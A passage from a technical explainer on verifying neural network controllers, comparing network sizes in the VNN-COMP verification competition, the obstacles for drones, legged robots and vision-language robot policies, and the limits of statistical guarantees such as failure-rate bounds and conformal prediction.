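Proofs about wide regions are easier when they don't have to track states through time. The contraction proof for a quadrotor with ten state variables needed only 100 boxes, though it didn't show that the quadrotor stays in the region.

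### Networks verified in isolation

Tools can handle much larger networks when they verify the network alone, without a plant. In VNN-COMP, the competition for this kind of verification, a typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a small set. The table gives some of the network sizes that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, with the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

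| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Claims | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Generated images of a car | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |

The largest networks in the table have about a thousand times as many parameters as the docking controller. But these tasks are easier than you would expect from the networks' size, because the sets of inputs are either small or have few dimensions. The networks that generate images of a car have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. In a typical task for image classifiers, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 to 8/255 of its range.

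In one group of tasks, a camera moves inside a room. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre would take about 50,000 such tasks.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so the network's size alone doesn't show how hard each task is.

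The networks here are also small when the set of inputs is as wide as in control. In one benchmark, the task is to decide whether a safety certificate for a control system holds everywhere in a bounded state space. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and three tools settled all 12 tasks.

How a network is trained also matters as much as its size. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 claims about each of several image classifiers. For networks trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255, it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the claims for the normal network and 14.3 per cent for a wider one. For networks trained to tolerate 8/255, it ran out of time on only 1.3 per cent at both widths, even though the claims covered pixel changes four times as large. However, these networks classified only about 57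 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84 per cent for the first two.

A closed-loop tool also has to analyse the network again at every control step. For the quadrotor's 192-neuron network, 50 steps means analysing 9,600 neurons in total, and the errors from each step carry into the next.

### Controllers in use

Akinwande and colleagues say that neural controllers are common in drones, autonomous cars and legged robots, but that today's tools can't handle the networks and nonlinear motion in these applications. The obstacles differ between machines.

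A racing drone has the same 12 basic state variables as the competition's quadrotor, and a controller that receives these variables directly can be small. But the drone's flight is much harder to enclose, because it tilts steeply, flies fast enough for air resistance to matter, and has to pass through a series of gates. The competition's quadrotor starts level and only has to reach a certain altitude. A proof for a whole race would also have to cover many more commands than the 50 in the competition.

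Legged robots have more state variables. A body that can move and turn freely has 12, and each joint adds an angle and a speed. A four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints therefore has 36 state variables, and a humanoid with 30 joints has 72. The quadrotor swarm also has 72, but its parts barely influence one another, whereas moving a humanoid's hip affects the whole body. Each footstep also changes the velocities abruptly. If the enclosure includes some states where the foot has landed and others where it is still in the air, the tool has to follow both possibilities, and there may be many combinations after a few steps.

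Robot policies built on large vision-language models combine a large network with a large input. Such models often have billions of parameters, and one billion is about 15,000 times as many as the docking controller has. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, the same input size as VGGNet16's. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the image changes as the robot moves. Jones's proofs about a language model with half a billion parameters cover only extremely small neighbourhoods of periodic orbits, so they don't show that these robot policies can be verified.

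An engineer can sometimes avoid these limits by verifying only part of the system. If a large network chooses the goal and a small one controls the motors, a proof about the small network can cover every goal the large one might choose within a given range, but it can't show that the chosen goal is sensible. An engineer can also give the network fewer sensor readings, as with the racing car's laser scanner, but the proof then applies only to a controller that uses that few readings in operation.

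### Statistical guarantees

If a proof is out of reach, repeated runs can still give a bound on how often the controller fails. Suppose that it fails with probability p in a run from a random start. The probability of N independent runs without failure is then

(1 - p)^N.

For a failure rate of p = 0.001 and N = 3,000 runs, the probability of finding no failure is 0.0497. A higher failure rate would make it smaller, so 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

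This formula doesn't include the number of state variables or the size of the network, so 3,000 runs give the same bound for the running example as for a humanoid with a billion-parameter network. The runs also don't need equations, so they can include cameras, contacts and anything else that is hard to model.

The guarantee is much weaker than a proof, though. If a robot starts 1,000 times a day and 0.1 per cent of its runs fail, it fails about once a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without failure. At ten seconds per run, that is almost a year of continuous operation, so in practice most of the runs have to be simulated. The bound then applies to the simulator, which may differ from the real robot.

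The bound also holds only for the distribution of starts used in the test. Suppose the test starts in the running example are spread evenly between -1.916 and 1.916. Only about 0.05 per cent of them lie beyond the unstable equilibria, so 3,000 runs have roughly a 21 per cent chance of including none of them. If the machine in use usually starts between 1.9 and 1.916, a part of the range that the test rarely sampled, about 6 per cent of its starts fail.

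Engineers also have to count every failure. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. If they then repair the controller, they need a new set of runs, because the old runs were of a different controller.

Statistical methods can also produce reachable sets. One of them, conformal prediction, works in four steps:

1. Build a model that predicts the trajectory.
2. Carry out new runs and record the largest prediction error in each.
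3. Sort these errors. With 999 runs, for example, take the 990th smallest.
4. Widen the predicted sets by this amount.

A new run from the same distribution then stays inside the widened sets with at least 99 per cent probability. This holds even if the model is poor, because larger errors widen the sets.

*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a quadcopter with 12 state variables that flies around an obstacle for 200 steps, and to a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables. The method treats the swimmer's simulator as a black box, which the tools in the closed-loop competition cannot do.

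The paper calls its sets "certified", but a run can still leave them, with a small probability. Results in verification competitions can also be probabilistic. Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, include conformal prediction among their methods, and NNV's developers say this approach scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. When either tool reports a property as verified, it is worth checking which method it used.
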